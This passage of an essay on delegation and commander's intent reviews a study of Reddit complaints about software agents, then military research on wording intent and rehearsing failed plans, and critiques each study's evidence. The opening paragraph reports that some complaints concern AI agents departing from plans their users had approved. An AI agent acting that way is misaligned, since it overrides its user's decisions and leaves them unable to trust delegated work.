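Evidence on delegating work to software includes complaints as well as experiments. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 descriptions of a software agent failing to do delegated work as its user expected. Of these, 11.5 per cent concerned departures from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved, and 0.5 per cent concerned a failure to adapt when circumstances changed. Mittal and colleagues do not claim that these shares of complaints show how common the failures are, which would require knowing how many tasks people delegated. People also complain only about failures they notice, and a user may not notice that an agent has carefully finished a plan that no longer made sense. The researchers also asked 73 experienced users about the same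 23 kinds of failure, with each person rating five. How often users had experienced a kind of failure was almost unrelated to how many complaints it drew (rank correlation 0.03).

### Wording the intent

In *Commander's Intent and Distributed Collaborating Teams*, researchers also tested whether changing the wording of a commander's intent helps teams work together better. Teams played a military computer game after receiving one of two intent statements, one of which expressed the goal in authoritative terms. The researchers expected this wording to help people remember the goal, which would help them form the same picture of the task and coordinate without instructions. Teams with the authoritative statement scored significantly better on measures of how they worked together.

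This is some reason to state a goal firmly. But a team can work together smoothly towards the wrong goal, as Murphy's three officers might have done. A statistically significant improvement may also be small, and a commander would want to know whether the wording still helps after the plan has failed.

A commander can state intent firmly in informal language. At an American training exercise, a brigade commander wrote a long statement of intent, most of which told each unit what to do. Later, a battalion commander asked him to clarify the battalion's mission. Somewhat frustrated, the brigade commander replied that this was his priority, and that if the battalion didn't get it right, another task force would be unable to get through. Those couple of sentences gave the battalion commander a priority and a reason for it, which the long statement had not done.

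### Rehearsing failed plans

All 16 company commanders in Shattuck and Woods's study had briefed their plans back to their superiors, and many still gave a different answer from their superior's when the plan failed. Shattuck and Woods suggest using hypothetical situations to check whether a subordinate has understood the intent.

A battalion can use the experiment as training. The commander's deputy writes three to five situation reports in which the plan has failed, or succeeded unexpectedly, but the intent still holds. The commander records what he would expect each subordinate to do and why, and the subordinates record what they would do. They watch the recordings together while the deputy looks for differences in their reasoning, even where the answers agree. Comparing the reasoning would have identified the three company commanders who were right by accident. The exercise needs only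 an order, a camera and a screen. The battalion commanders in the original study said they had learned a great deal, but that doesn't show that their company commanders would match them more often next time.

In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Angus Fletcher, who studies storytelling, and Lieutenant Colonel Tom Gaines describe exercises for officers who lose contact with their superiors. The commander reduces his intent to one critical action and the reason for it, and each subordinate leader does the same for the people below him. If events then seem to make the plan unworkable, a leader first vividly recalls a past success in a similar situation. If his pulse settles, he keeps to the original objective. If it stays high, he returns to the reason for the mission and takes the first good course of action he can find.

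Rehearsing the reason for a mission is sensible, and looking for a good plan instead of the best one should help officers who wait for certainty. The pulse test is much less convincing, because a captain's calm is not a reliable sign that he is right about the enemy column. He would do better to check whether the column has left the road. Fletcher and Gaines write that they tested their method in scientific trials, but their essay doesn't give the results.

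Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014) published a measurement in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*. They developed a pocket-sized folding card that guides a company commander through a conversation with his junior leaders. He describes a situation, changes it with "what if" questions, and asks the others what they would do and why. He then explains how their answers compare with what he would want. Commanders in early interviews tended to ask one "what if" after another without discussing the reasons, so they designed the card to have commanders explore one at a time.

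The situations need not involve combat. In one example, a soldier returning from leave reports that he saw a comrade's wife flirting with several men in a bar. The comrade's marriage is already in trouble, but he is still doing his job. The junior leader has to decide what to do, and whether to act differently if the comrade is about to go on leave himself. No order would cover this, and it isn't enough for a commander to say that the mission comes first.

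In the trial, 166 soldiers in 49 teams used the method for 45 to 75 minutes. Before and after, the researchers measured how closely the subordinates' answers matched their leader's. The match improved significantly, as did the teams' cohesion, and 70 per cent of participants said they had learned something about their leader's intent.

The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from answering similar questions twice, or from an hour's conversation about anything. Many participants were captains on a course whom the researchers had assigned to random teams with random leaders. People who barely know each other have a lot to learn in an hour, so a company that has trained together for a year might gain less. The second measurement came straight after the conversation, so it couldn't show whether the gain lasted.

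Orvis and colleagues therefore have evidence that such training can bring people's stated views closer together for an afternoon. An army could test whether it helps when a plan fails by having half its battalions rehearse failed plans while the other half spend the same time on ordinary planning. A month later, it could give all of them new situation reports. Experienced officers who didn't know which battalions had rehearsed could then judge whether each company commander's answer served the intent.
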